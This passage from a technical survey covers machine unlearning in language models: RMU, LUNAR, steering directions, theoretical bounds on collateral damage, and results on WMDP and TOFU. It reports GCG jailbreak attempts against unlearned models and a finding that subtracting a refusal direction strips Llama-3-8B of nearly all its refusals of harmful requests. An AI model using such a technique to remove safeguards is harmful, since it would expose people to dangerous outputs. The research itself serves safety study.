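A loss on output probabilities does not specify where in the network the change happens. Another group of methods applies the loss to the hidden states at one layer. The later layers then receive hidden states unlike those they were trained on, and the model responds to the forget text with incoherent answers or refusals.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

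Li and colleagues published the best-known of these methods, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), together with the WMDP benchmark. RMU is still a common baseline on WMDP, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each entry of a hidden state, and rescale the resulting vector to length 1. This vector, $\mathbf{u}$, stays the same throughout training.
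3. Run forget text through the model in training and measure how far each token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ is from $c\mathbf{u}$, where $c$ is a fixed number.
4. Run retain text through both models and measure how far apart their hidden states are at layer $\ell$.
5. Adjust the feed-forward weights in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ to reduce a weighted sum of the two squared distances, and repeat for a few hundred batches.

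For a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens, with $\mathbf{h}_t$ the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\left\|\mathbf{h}_t - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\left\|\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_t^{\text{orig}}\right\|^2\right].$$

The coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes drift on retain text. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$. A forget token whose hidden state starts near zero is 6.5 away from its target and adds about 42 to the loss. A retain token adds the same amount if its hidden state drifts by 0.19. For Yi-34B, they used $c = 300$ and $\alpha = 350$, which allows more drift relative to the size of the push.

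Unlike the loss used in gradient ascent, this loss is bounded below. Its gradient with respect to a forget token's hidden state is proportional to $\mathbf{h}_t - c\mathbf{u}$, so it shrinks as the hidden state approaches the target. Training also takes little compute because it doesn't use the layers after $\ell$.

The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ matters less for forgetting than its length. Li and colleagues' first version, called CUT, steered hidden states towards the ones a novice's text would produce. When they analyzed the method, they found that the benefit came from making the hidden states longer, and that random vectors of the same length worked equally well. In Yi-34B, the hidden states on hazardous biology text grew sharply longer after about 200 training steps. On ordinary biology text, which the loss did not include, their length stayed roughly the same.

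In Li and colleagues' revised results, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and its MMLU score from 58.1% to 57.1%. Yi-34B's scores fell from 75.3% to 30.7% on biology and from 72.6% to 70.6% on MMLU. The three older methods they tried on Zephyr removed less of the targeted knowledge and did more damage to the model's general abilities. For example, SCRUB, which pushes the model's output distribution on forget text away from the original model's, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and cut MMLU to 51.2%. It also reduced the MT-Bench conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43, whereas RMU reduced it to 7.10. But RMU also removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects closest to its targets.

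### Why a random hidden state produces nonsense

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offer an explanation of what happens downstream. They assume that training has worked, so that every forget token has the hidden state $c\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for everything the later layers do, $J$ for its matrix of derivatives at $c\mathbf{u}$, and $\mathbf{W}$ for the final matrix that produces the logits. Then

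$$\text{logits} \approx \mathbf{W}\,g(c\mathbf{u}) + \mathbf{W}J\boldsymbol{\epsilon}.$$

The first term is the same for every forget prompt, so a prompt can influence the answer only through the small error. Dang and colleagues expect such logits to be close to random, which would leave the model with little confidence in any one token.

They tested this on 3,260 WMDP questions by having Zephyr-7B generate 30 tokens for each and recording the largest logit at every token. After RMU, the largest logits were lower and varied less. This measurement is stronger evidence than the algebra, because the fixed term $\mathbf{W}g(c\mathbf{u})$ could itself contain one very high logit, in which case the model would produce the same wrong token with great confidence. However, the largest logit is only a rough gauge of confidence, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

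The same idealised case helps to explain why RMU models repeat themselves. If all the tokens in a passage have identical hidden states at layer $\ell$, the next attention block averages identical vectors, so its output is the same whatever the attention weights are. Every position then stays identical through the remaining layers, and the model predicts the same next token everywhere. Real outputs come close to this. Li and colleagues attacked Yi-34B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters to add to a question so that a model will answer it. On the two questions they tried, the attack worked on the original model within 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, the RMU model was still producing gibberish, and its reply to the biology question was mostly the letter "A" and the word "More", repeated many times.

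Dang and colleagues attribute this resistance to GCG's reliance on gradients. GCG chooses characters by following the gradient of its loss with respect to the prompt, and that gradient is close to zero if the hidden state no longer depends on the prompt. The attack's failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Layer depth and the adaptive version

With $c$ fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked on Zephyr-7B when they placed the loss at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed at layers 11 to 31. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth. In the early layers they were shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them towards that length. In the later layers they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss never converged. This is an empirical result, since the formula doesn't prevent vectors from shrinking. The later layers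 were also less sensitive to added noise, so they need a bigger disturbance for the same effect on the output.

A larger $c$ brought the hidden states' direction closer to $\mathbf{u}$ and lowered WMDP accuracy faster, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy more. Dang and colleagues derive the link between $c$ and direction by treating $c$ as a quantity to optimise. In RMU the developer fixes $c$ beforehand, so here too their measurements are better evidence than the derivation.

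Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed length with a multiple of the original hidden state's length:

$$c\,\mathbf{u} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \beta\left\|\mathbf{h}^{\text{orig}}\right\|\mathbf{u}.$$

With the reported value $\beta = 5$, the target at every layer is five times as long as the hidden state it replaces. The developer still has to search for a good $\beta$, but no longer needs a separate $c$ for each layer. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by about 16 percentage points more than RMU did. At layer 7, where RMU already works, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 56.8%.

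Dang and colleagues also repeated their Zephyr experiments with the retain sets that Li and colleagues had set aside in favour of Wikitext. At 26 of the 29 layers they tried, biology accuracy stayed at 62% or higher, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. At layers 6 and 10 it fell below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to about 30%. They attribute these results to overlap in wording between the forget and retain sets. However, they kept the settings they had used with Wikitext, and different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ might have lowered biology accuracy with less damage to MMLU.

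### LUNAR: redirecting to a refusal

Gibberish is a poor response to give a user, and it makes the unlearning obvious. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, keep the idea of moving hidden states but choose a destination where the model already behaves sensibly. They collect reference prompts that the model declines to answer. These can be harmful requests that set off its safety training, or questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. Then they compute a redirection vector,

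$$\mathbf{r} = \text{mean of } \mathbf{a}^{\text{orig}} \text{ over reference prompts} - \text{mean of } \mathbf{a}^{\text{orig}} \text{ over the forget set},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the output of the feed-forward block at the chosen layer. In the notation of *TULIP* (2026), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\left\|\mathbf{a} - \left(\mathbf{a}^{\text{orig}} + c\,\mathbf{r}\right)\right\| + \mathbb{E}_{R}\left\|\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}^{\text{orig}}\right\|.$$

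Shen and colleagues' own formula has $c = 1$. Training usually changes only one weight matrix, the second in one layer's feed-forward block.

With $c = 1$, the shift puts the average forget prompt exactly where the average reference prompt was. It also preserves the differences between forget prompts, whereas RMU sends them all to the same point. If training reached its target exactly, subtracting $\mathbf{r}$ would recover the block's original outputs. Shen and colleagues tried this on models that had unlearned facts from PISTOL, a benchmark built on invented companies. The share of words matching the correct answers stayed at zero for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and reached 0.16 for Qwen2-7B. They suggest that training stops short of the exact target, and that recalling a precise fact requires a more exact hidden state than refusing does.

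Fitting the trained matrix is a linear regression because no nonlinear step follows it inside its block, and Shen and colleagues write out the solution. If a retained token and a forget token give the matrix the same input, no choice of weights can change one output without changing the other.

The correct answer to one PISTOL question is 06-02-1998, the effective date of a contract between two of the companies. A model retrained without that contract gave a false date in 2002, and a model unlearned with NPO gave one in 2019. After LUNAR, Llama-2-7B replied that it "cannot determine the effective date" and named both companies. This reply is far more useful than RMU's string of repeated letters, but Shen and colleagues did not test RMU, so the comparison is between different models and different kinds of question.

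The main score combines word overlap with the forgotten answers and lost overlap on the retained ones, and zero is ideal. On PISTOL, Llama-2-7B scored 7.8 after LUNAR, 22.8 after DPO training and 34.1 after retraining. LUNAR does better than retraining because avoiding the words of the old answer lowers the score, whereas a model that never saw the contract guesses, and its guesses can share words with that answer. On TOFU, which has longer answers, the same model scored 14.9 after LUNAR and 15.2 after DPO.

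### What happens when the direction has a meaning

If a random direction and a refusal direction both cause forgetting, other directions might too. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to a property such as truthfulness. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the hidden states of prompts with the property from those of prompts without it, and used its weights, rescaled to length 1, as the direction $\mathbf{v}$. One version of their method trains the hidden states of forget text towards $\mathbf{h}^{\text{orig}} + c\mathbf{v}$. Another subtracts the part of the hidden state along $\mathbf{v}$. As with RMU, the forget text came from WMDP and the retain text was Wikitext.

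The table gives results for the version that adds a direction, in per cent.

| Test | Model | Before unlearning | Random direction | Chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
| Negative film reviews labelled negative, after a push towards positive sentiment | Zephyr-7B | 82.5 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Harmless requests refused, after a push towards refusal | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
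| Correct capital given only a country's name, after a push towards that task | Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 |

In each of these runs, accuracy on WMDP fell to within about two points of its level with a random direction. Subtracting a direction could reverse a behaviour. When Dang and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction, Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests dropped from 98.1% to 1.9%, so an unlearning run meant to make a model safer could remove its other safeguards. The effects were weaker for mathematical reasoning, where the largest gains came with incomplete forgetting and a marked drop on MMLU.

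These results suggest that the forgetting comes from moving the hidden state far from its original value, and requires no information about the target facts. In a further experiment that supports this, Dang and colleagues drew a new random direction at every training step. WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed direction lowered it to 26.5%. If the random directions are spread evenly, they average out to zero, so the best fit to the changing target is to leave the hidden state where it is. Hidden states on WMDP text ended up with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), compared with 0.11 for a fixed direction.

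The side effects are also evidence of poor isolation. Film reviews and the names of countries are unrelated to hazardous biology, so a change confined to the forget text would not have changed the model's answers about them. Even random directions sometimes caused side effects. After one such run, Mistral-7B answered 93.2% of the positive film reviews with neither "positive" nor "negative".

Fine-tuning still achieves some selectivity. When Dang and colleagues instead added the truthfulness direction at run time, the model's truthfulness improved, but its WMDP score either stayed the same or fell together with its MMLU score. They concede that their methods may only mask the target knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* similarly describes RMU as a flood of "junk" in the hidden states.

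### Why choosing a layer is not localisation

RMU changes the feed-forward weights of three of the 32 layers in Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues chose feed-forward weights because earlier research had associated them with stored facts, but they chose the layers by trial and error. They tried the loss at different layers, from the third to the last, and settled on layer 7 for Zephyr-7B, which means updating layers 5 to 7, and on layer 15 for Yi-34B. This search finds the layers where the intervention gives good scores. It doesn't test where the model stores its knowledge of biology, so changing only three layers doesn't show that RMU acts on the place where that knowledge is stored.

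Shen and colleagues choose LUNAR's layer by the quality of the refusals it produces. For each layer, they measure how similar the model's responses are to a reference answer that apologises for lacking the information, then subtract their similarity to irrelevant excuses (such as the request being dangerous). They choose the layer with the highest score. *TULIP*, according to its full title, identifies layers separately for each input.

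Dang and colleagues' 2024 paper reports Adaptive RMU's results layer by layer. Some of its figures for Yi-6B, in per cent, show how little the choice of layer says about storage:

| Layer with the loss | Layers updated | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| 7 | 5–7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 6–8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| 13 | 11–13 | 26.0 | 24.3 | 57.0 |
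| 19 | 17–19 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 56.7 |

Updating layers 5 to 7, 11 to 13 or 17 to 19 gave nearly the same result. These sets do not overlap, so at most one of them can contain most of the weights that hold the biology knowledge. At least two of the runs therefore brought accuracy close to guessing without changing most of those weights. Updating layers 6 to 8 did almost nothing, although two of those layers also belong to the first successful set. This pattern is easier to explain by whether training pushed the hidden states far enough than by where the knowledge is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes only three layers.

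## Mathematical arguments about why forgetting spreads

The weights in any layer a developer trains are also used for other knowledge. A linear model with one forget example and one retain example is enough to show how a change aimed at one affects the other, and much of the theory of collateral damage builds on this case.

### Overlap in a linear model

A linear model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\theta \cdot x$ for an input vector $x$. Let the forget input $x_f$ and the retain input $x_r$ both have length 1, and let $c = x_f \cdot x_r$ be their overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The gradient of the squared error on the forget example is a multiple of $x_f$, so a gradient step adds $d\,x_f$ to the weights for some number $d$. The two predictions shift by

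$$x_f \cdot (d\,x_f) = d, \qquad x_r \cdot (d\,x_f) = c\,d.$$

If the model fitted the retain example exactly, its squared error there rises from zero to $c^2d^2$. The error rises by $0.01d^2$ when the overlap $c$ is 0.1 and by $0.25d^2$, 25 times as much, when it is 0.5. If the model was already wrong by $e$, its new squared error is $(e + cd)^2$, which can be smaller than before if $cd$ and $e$ have opposite signs.

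To protect the retain example exactly, the update has to be at right angles to $x_r$. Subtracting the part of $x_f$ that lies along $x_r$ leaves $x_f - c\,x_r$, which has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Adding this vector to the weights shifts the forget prediction by only $1-c^2$, so a full shift of $d$ requires

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{d}{1-c^2}\,(x_f - c\,x_r), \qquad \|\Delta\theta\| = \frac{|d|}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

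The unprotected update has length $|d|$. The protected one is 1.15 times as long at $c = 0.5$, about 2.3 times at $c = 0.9$ and 7.1 times at $c = 0.99$. At $c = 1$ the inputs are identical, so no update can separate them.

The extra length matters because it can increase the update's effect on examples the developer did not protect. Suppose, with made-up figures, that $c = 0.9$ and that a third example has an overlap of 0.5 with the forget example and 0.2 with the retain example. The unprotected update shifts the third example's prediction by $0.5d$. The protected update shifts it by $(0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.2)d/0.19 \approx 1.7d$, which is more than three times as far and more than it shifts the forget example's prediction.

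### From inputs to gradients

In a language model, gradients take the place of inputs. Write $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the average forget and retain losses. A small step of $\eta\,g_f$, which raises the forget loss, changes the retain loss by about $\eta\,g_r \cdot g_f$. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, ask when damage is unavoidable if a step can have length at most $R$ and must raise the forget loss by at least $Q$. Rearranged, their answer is that the retain loss has to rise exactly when

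$$c > \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{Q}{R\,\|g_f\|}\right)^2},$$

where $c$ is now the cosine between the two gradients. The product $R\|g_f\|$ is the most forgetting that a step of that length can produce. A developer who wants half of it can avoid damage up to $c = 0.87$, and one who wants 90% of it only up to $c = 0.44$.

In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026) derive the same factor by requiring a step of fixed length to leave the retain loss unchanged. Such a step achieves only $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as much forgetting as an unconstrained step of the same length. They also measured $c$, which was positive in every setting they tried. It was low when an image classifier had to forget a whole class and high when it had to forget randomly chosen images. It was also high for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, so the conflict is present in at least one language model.

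These results are only first-order, meaning that they treat the loss as linear over each step. Cai and colleagues show that even a perfectly protected step can change the retain loss by up to $\tfrac{1}{2}M\|\Delta\theta\|^2$, where $M$ is a bound on the curvature of the loss. Making a step 2.3 times as long raises that limit about fivefold. The first-order account is also uninformative when the model already fits the retained data exactly, because $g_r$ and the predicted damage are then both zero, although the linear model shows actual damage of $c^2d^2$. And because $g_r$ is an average, a step can leave the average unchanged while some retained examples get worse and others get better.

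Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work out what happens with many examples at once, using the retrained model as their reference. For gradient difference, the method that combines gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss, they solve linear regression exactly. With a single forget example, the gap between the unlearned and retrained predictions for any input $x$ is

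$$\frac{\rho\,k(x, x_f)}{n - \rho\,k(x_f, x_f)}\;e, \qquad k(x, x') = x^{\top} H_r^{-1} x'.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\rho$ is the weight on the forget term, and $e$ is the retrained model's error on the forget example. The matrix $H_r$ is the curvature of the retain loss, so $k$ is a kind of overlap that gives less weight to directions the retained data already constrain. The gap disappears only if $\rho$, the overlap or $e$ is zero. Gradient difference therefore does not generally reproduce the retrained model, even when training minimises its loss perfectly. As $\rho\,k(x_f, x_f)$ approaches $n$, the gap grows without limit.

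For neural networks, the formula is an approximation. On small image classifiers, its predictions for retained images had correlations of 0.72 to 0.97 with the actual gaps for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, but only for models that had barely moved from the retrained one. For Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, Zhao and colleagues computed rough overlap scores before unlearning. The scores partly predicted which retained examples would change most, with rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.49 (1 would be the same order). This was about as accurate as ranking examples by their loss or gradient size, and the scores did not predict how large the damage would be.

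### Neighbours of the forget set

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, ask which retained examples suffer most, and they count only damage that retraining would not have caused. They begin with linear regression, assuming more examples than weights, inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and labels that follow a linear rule plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The model trains on all $n$ examples and then takes $T$ steps of gradient ascent, of size $\eta$, on one of them. If the deleted input $x_f$ has length 1, the model's expected squared error on a retained example $x_q$ exceeds the retrained model's by

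$$\sigma^2\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2\,\left[(1 + 2\eta)^T - 1\right]^2,$$

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The squared overlap is back, now multiplied by a factor that depends on how long the ascent runs. With $\eta = 0.05$, that factor is 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the damage by 13. The noise matters because gradient ascent amplifies whatever error the model already makes on the deleted example. With no error there would be no gradient, and nothing would happen.

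Dolgova and Stich also analyze random labels, another common way to unlearn in image classifiers. Their model is a logistic regression that has at least as many weights as examples and fits every training example exactly. Without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), each retained example's logit shifts by a weighted sum of the shifts in the forget logits. For a single forget example with unit-length inputs, the weight is $c$, as in the overlap rule.

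Dolgova and Stich's most useful result for judging unlearning methods concerns an algorithm that also trains on the entire retain set. They prove that, as weight decay goes to zero, its predictions on the retained examples return to those of the retrained model. Its predictions on unseen examples near the forget set can still differ. Suppose a retained example with a logit of 3 and a forget example have an overlap of 0.8 (again, the figures are made up). A retrained model would give the forget example a logit of 2.4, but random labels drive it to 0. An unseen input of unit length halfway between the two would have a logit of 2.85 after retraining and 1.58 after unlearning, so its probability would fall from 0.95 to 0.83. A test on the retain set would not detect this drop, because the retained example keeps its logit of 3.

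They tested these ideas on image classifiers. In the main experiment, they tried to make a network forget half of its training pictures of couches. The network had been trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Images | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retained images | 99.9 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Retained couches | 99.7 | 66.6 | 88.2 |
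| Deleted couches | 47.4 | 68.6 | 73.2 |
| All unseen images | 72.1 | 69.6 | 67.9 |
| Unseen couches | 49.6 | 31.0 | 50.2 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 1.3 points across all retained images and by 33 points on the retained couches. Accuracy was then almost the same on the retained couches as on the couches to be forgotten, so the forgetting was hardly selective among couches. The random-label runs fit the theory less well, since accuracy on unseen couches was no worse than after retraining. Still, when Dolgova and Stich grouped all the images by their similarity to the deleted ones, results on the most similar groups deviated most from those of the retrained model, for both retained and unseen images.

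How far this carries over to language models is untested. The proofs assume an exact fit, which is roughly true for facts learned from a small fine-tuning set such as TOFU, whose answers Llama-2-7B could reproduce almost word for word, but false for pretraining text, where the loss stays well above zero. The proofs also treat $x$ as a fixed description of each example, but unlearning changes a language model's hidden states, and methods such as RMU are designed to do this. The general prediction that damage concentrates near the forget set is easier to test than the exact formulas and depends on fewer assumptions.

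### Fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge

In TOFU and similar benchmarks, a model learns new facts and an algorithm then tries to remove some of them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, argue that this is easier than removing what a model learned in pretraining. They start with a short proof that if fine-tuning moved the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0 + \Delta$, then subtracting $\Delta$ restores the original model, which removes the new facts without affecting anything it knew before.

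No such earlier model exists for pretrained knowledge. Chew and colleagues let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the model's score on the target knowledge has to fall, and make three assumptions about small changes to the weights:

- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement, so forgetting requires a movement of at least $\gamma/K$.
- The score on other knowledge has a slope of at most $\varepsilon_0$ at the starting point, because the model is already near its best there.
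- Any movement of length $\delta$, in any direction, also costs at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\delta^2$ of the score on other knowledge.

If $\varepsilon_0$ is less than $\mu\gamma/2K$, these assumptions imply

$$\text{loss of other knowledge} \;\geq\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} \;>\; 0.$$

With made-up values of $K = 2$, $\mu = 0.8$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weights must move by at least 0.5, and the damage to retained knowledge is at least 0.05. Doubling the required forgetting raises the minimum damage sixfold, to 0.3.

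The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues call strong. Taken literally, it is false for many language models. If the final matrix is separate from the input embeddings, adding the same vector to every row does no damage, because it shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The proof needs the assumption only for changes that make the model forget the target, but this narrower version comes close to assuming the conclusion that every way of forgetting harms something else. The first two assumptions are more plausible for small changes, although nobody has measured the constants for a large model. The theorem is best read as a precise statement of what entanglement would have to mean for damage to be unavoidable.

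Reversing fine-tuning to remove knowledge without harming the rest has limits too. Fine-tuning on TOFU teaches the model about the authors to be forgotten and the authors to be kept in the same run, so reversing it would erase both. A developer would have to go back to the original weights and fine-tune again on the retained authors alone, which is how Maini and colleagues build their reference model. This takes little compute, but there is no equivalent for a fact about viruses that a model learned in pretraining. An algorithm that starts from the fine-tuned weights may also fail to find a solution that leaves other knowledge intact, since the proof shows only that one exists.

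Chew and colleagues compared the unlearning of real faces and landmarks with that of invented people and landmarks in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass over the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, some of which removed almost no knowledge or destroyed the model. These results measure how quickly each kind of knowledge disappears, not the retention cost in the theorem. Both the fine-tuning and the unlearning used low-rank adapters, so training all the weights might give a different result.

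Failure on benchmarks that teach facts and then remove them is therefore more informative than success. A method that damages the model's knowledge of the retained authors in TOFU has failed a task known to have an easy solution. Success is weak evidence that a method could remove pretrained knowledge as cleanly, because the method may have done little more than undo recent fine-tuning.

### Training order

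*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) shows that unlearning algorithms that use only gradients from the forget set cannot in general match a retrained model, because the result of unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned its data.

The proof concerns linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with a penalty at each stage for moving far from the previous weights, so they end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. For a single forget input $x_f$ of length 1, each step multiplies the difference between the models' weights along $x_f$ by $1 + 2\eta$, because gradient ascent changes a model more the larger its error is. With $\eta = 0.05$, two models whose predictions for the forget example differ by 0.01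 will differ by about 1.2 after 50 steps. The gap also grows on other inputs, to the extent that they overlap with the forget data. Since the models move apart without limit, they cannot both stay close to one retrained model.

The result of retraining also depends on training order, so each unlearned model should arguably have its own retrained model as a target. Gradient ascent still fails in the long run, because the two targets stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating. Using separate targets matters more for short runs, where retraining might preserve part of the difference between two unlearned models.

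Language models meet the main premise, since developers train them in stages and a person who downloads one rarely knows its full history. Linear predictions and squared error are simplifications, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model went through four stages of fine-tuning, on general instructions, the fictional authors in TOFU, mathematics, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. Only the position of the refusal stage varied. They then made the models unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO.

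After one pass of gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal in Llama-3.1-8B fell by 14.9 if the model had learned refusals first, and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, models forgot refusals most slowly when they had learned them last, which makes it harder to explain Chew and colleagues' curves by recency alone. Side effects also varied between training orders, and for some models the change in accuracy on a test of school mathematics differed by more than 20 percentage points.

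Training order also affected whether forgetting spread from one wording of an answer to another. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B two wordings of an unsafe answer to each of 40 requests, together with a refusal, and then unlearned one of the wordings. Only that wording became less likely under four of the six training orders, but both did under the other two. The same algorithm can therefore suppress a single wording in one model and the whole answer in another that learned the same data in a different order.

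These experiments show that the models diverge, but they were not designed to measure how far each model is from its retrained counterpart. The theorem covers only gradient ascent, whose updates do not fade as training continues. It does not apply to methods that also use retained data, including gradient difference and RMU.

### Unlearning from the forget set alone

An algorithm that uses no retained data faces a more basic obstacle, which remains even with unlimited computation. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) illustrates it with a simple learner that returns the leftmost positive point in a dataset of points on a line. If one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9, the learner returns 3 for both. Retraining without the point at 3 would give 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. The unlearning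 algorithm receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so it cannot produce the correct result for both.

Their first theorem generalises this. If $N$ datasets produce the same model, but retraining after the same deletion gives well-separated models, the algorithm has to divide its output probability among $N$ targets, so at least one target gets a probability of at most $1/N$. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, Radić and colleagues conclude that no useful algorithm of this kind can guarantee any fixed degree of closeness to retraining across all datasets.

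To support exact unlearning, the model has to store more about its training data than it needs for making predictions. Radić and colleagues calculate how much for the leftmost-point learner with 200 examples and 3,200 possible positions, under a distribution of datasets chosen for the proof. The learner's ordinary output carries 4 bits of information about the data, but to support exact unlearning of up to 100 examples, the model has to carry at least 400 bits.

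Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, can have the same problem. Suppose a category has its own weight and equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$ labels, so the weight is zero. Removing one $+1$ label and retraining gives a weight of $-1/(1+\lambda)$ if there were originally two labels and $-1/(3+\lambda)$ if there were four, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The original weight is zero in both cases, so the number of labels cannot be recovered from it.

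Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss fit this setting exactly, because their only inputs are the model and the forget set. However, the guarantee that Radić and colleagues rule out is much stricter than what language-model developers normally need. It has to hold for every possible dataset and every deletion request up to a certain size, so unlearning may still work for a developer with one model and one forget set. Language models also memorise a good deal of their training text, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether the models store the particular information that unlearning would need and whether an algorithm could extract it. The theorem does not apply to methods that use a retain set, but a small sample such as Wikitext supplies the missing information only if it covers the knowledge that the deletion affects. Storing more about the training data in the weights would be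 an awkward solution for privacy, since personal data is erased to stop models from holding it.

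## Measurements of what else is lost after unlearning

If the overlap rule holds for language models, unlearning should do most of its damage to knowledge close to the forget set. Researchers can check this by testing a model on knowledge at several distances from the target, before and after unlearning. In experiments of this kind since 2024, the damage has consistently faded with distance. The amount of damage has varied widely, largely because researchers used different algorithms and chose their test questions in different ways.

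### Early results from TOFU and WMDP

Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget ten of the 200 invented authors in TOFU. They scored its answers during unlearning with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Scores fell on all four sets of questions, more so on those closer to the forget set. They dropped sharply for both the forgotten and the retained invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for general world facts. Maini and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of "knowledge entanglement".

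Performance fell most on questions about the retained authors, even though gradient difference trains on some of those questions. The model learned about the retained and forgotten authors in the same short fine-tuning run, but it learned about real authors and world facts in pretraining. If fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove, as Chew and colleagues found in vision-language models, performance on the retained authors would fall most even if closeness of subject made no difference. The gap between real authors and world facts is better evidence that closeness of subject matters, since the model learned about both in pretraining.

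The measured loss also depends on the score. On questions about real authors, ROUGE-L fell while the probability of the correct answer was better preserved, so part of the apparent loss of knowledge was a change in what the model wrote.

WMDP targets knowledge from pretraining, which avoids the problem of recent fine-tuning. Li and colleagues broke down the results for CUT, the first version of RMU, by subject. The table shows percentage accuracy, where random guessing would score 25.

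| Questions | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
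| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Both models scored close to chance on virology after unlearning, yet their MMLU averages fell by only 1.5 and 3.9 points. Yi-34B, the more capable model, lost more than Zephyr-7B in three of the four neighbouring subjects, and its score in computer security fell by 38 points.

Some of this loss may be legitimate, since a model that had never seen the hazardous research papers would probably know a little less virology. But leaving out those papers seems very unlikely to reduce a model to guessing at introductory questions.

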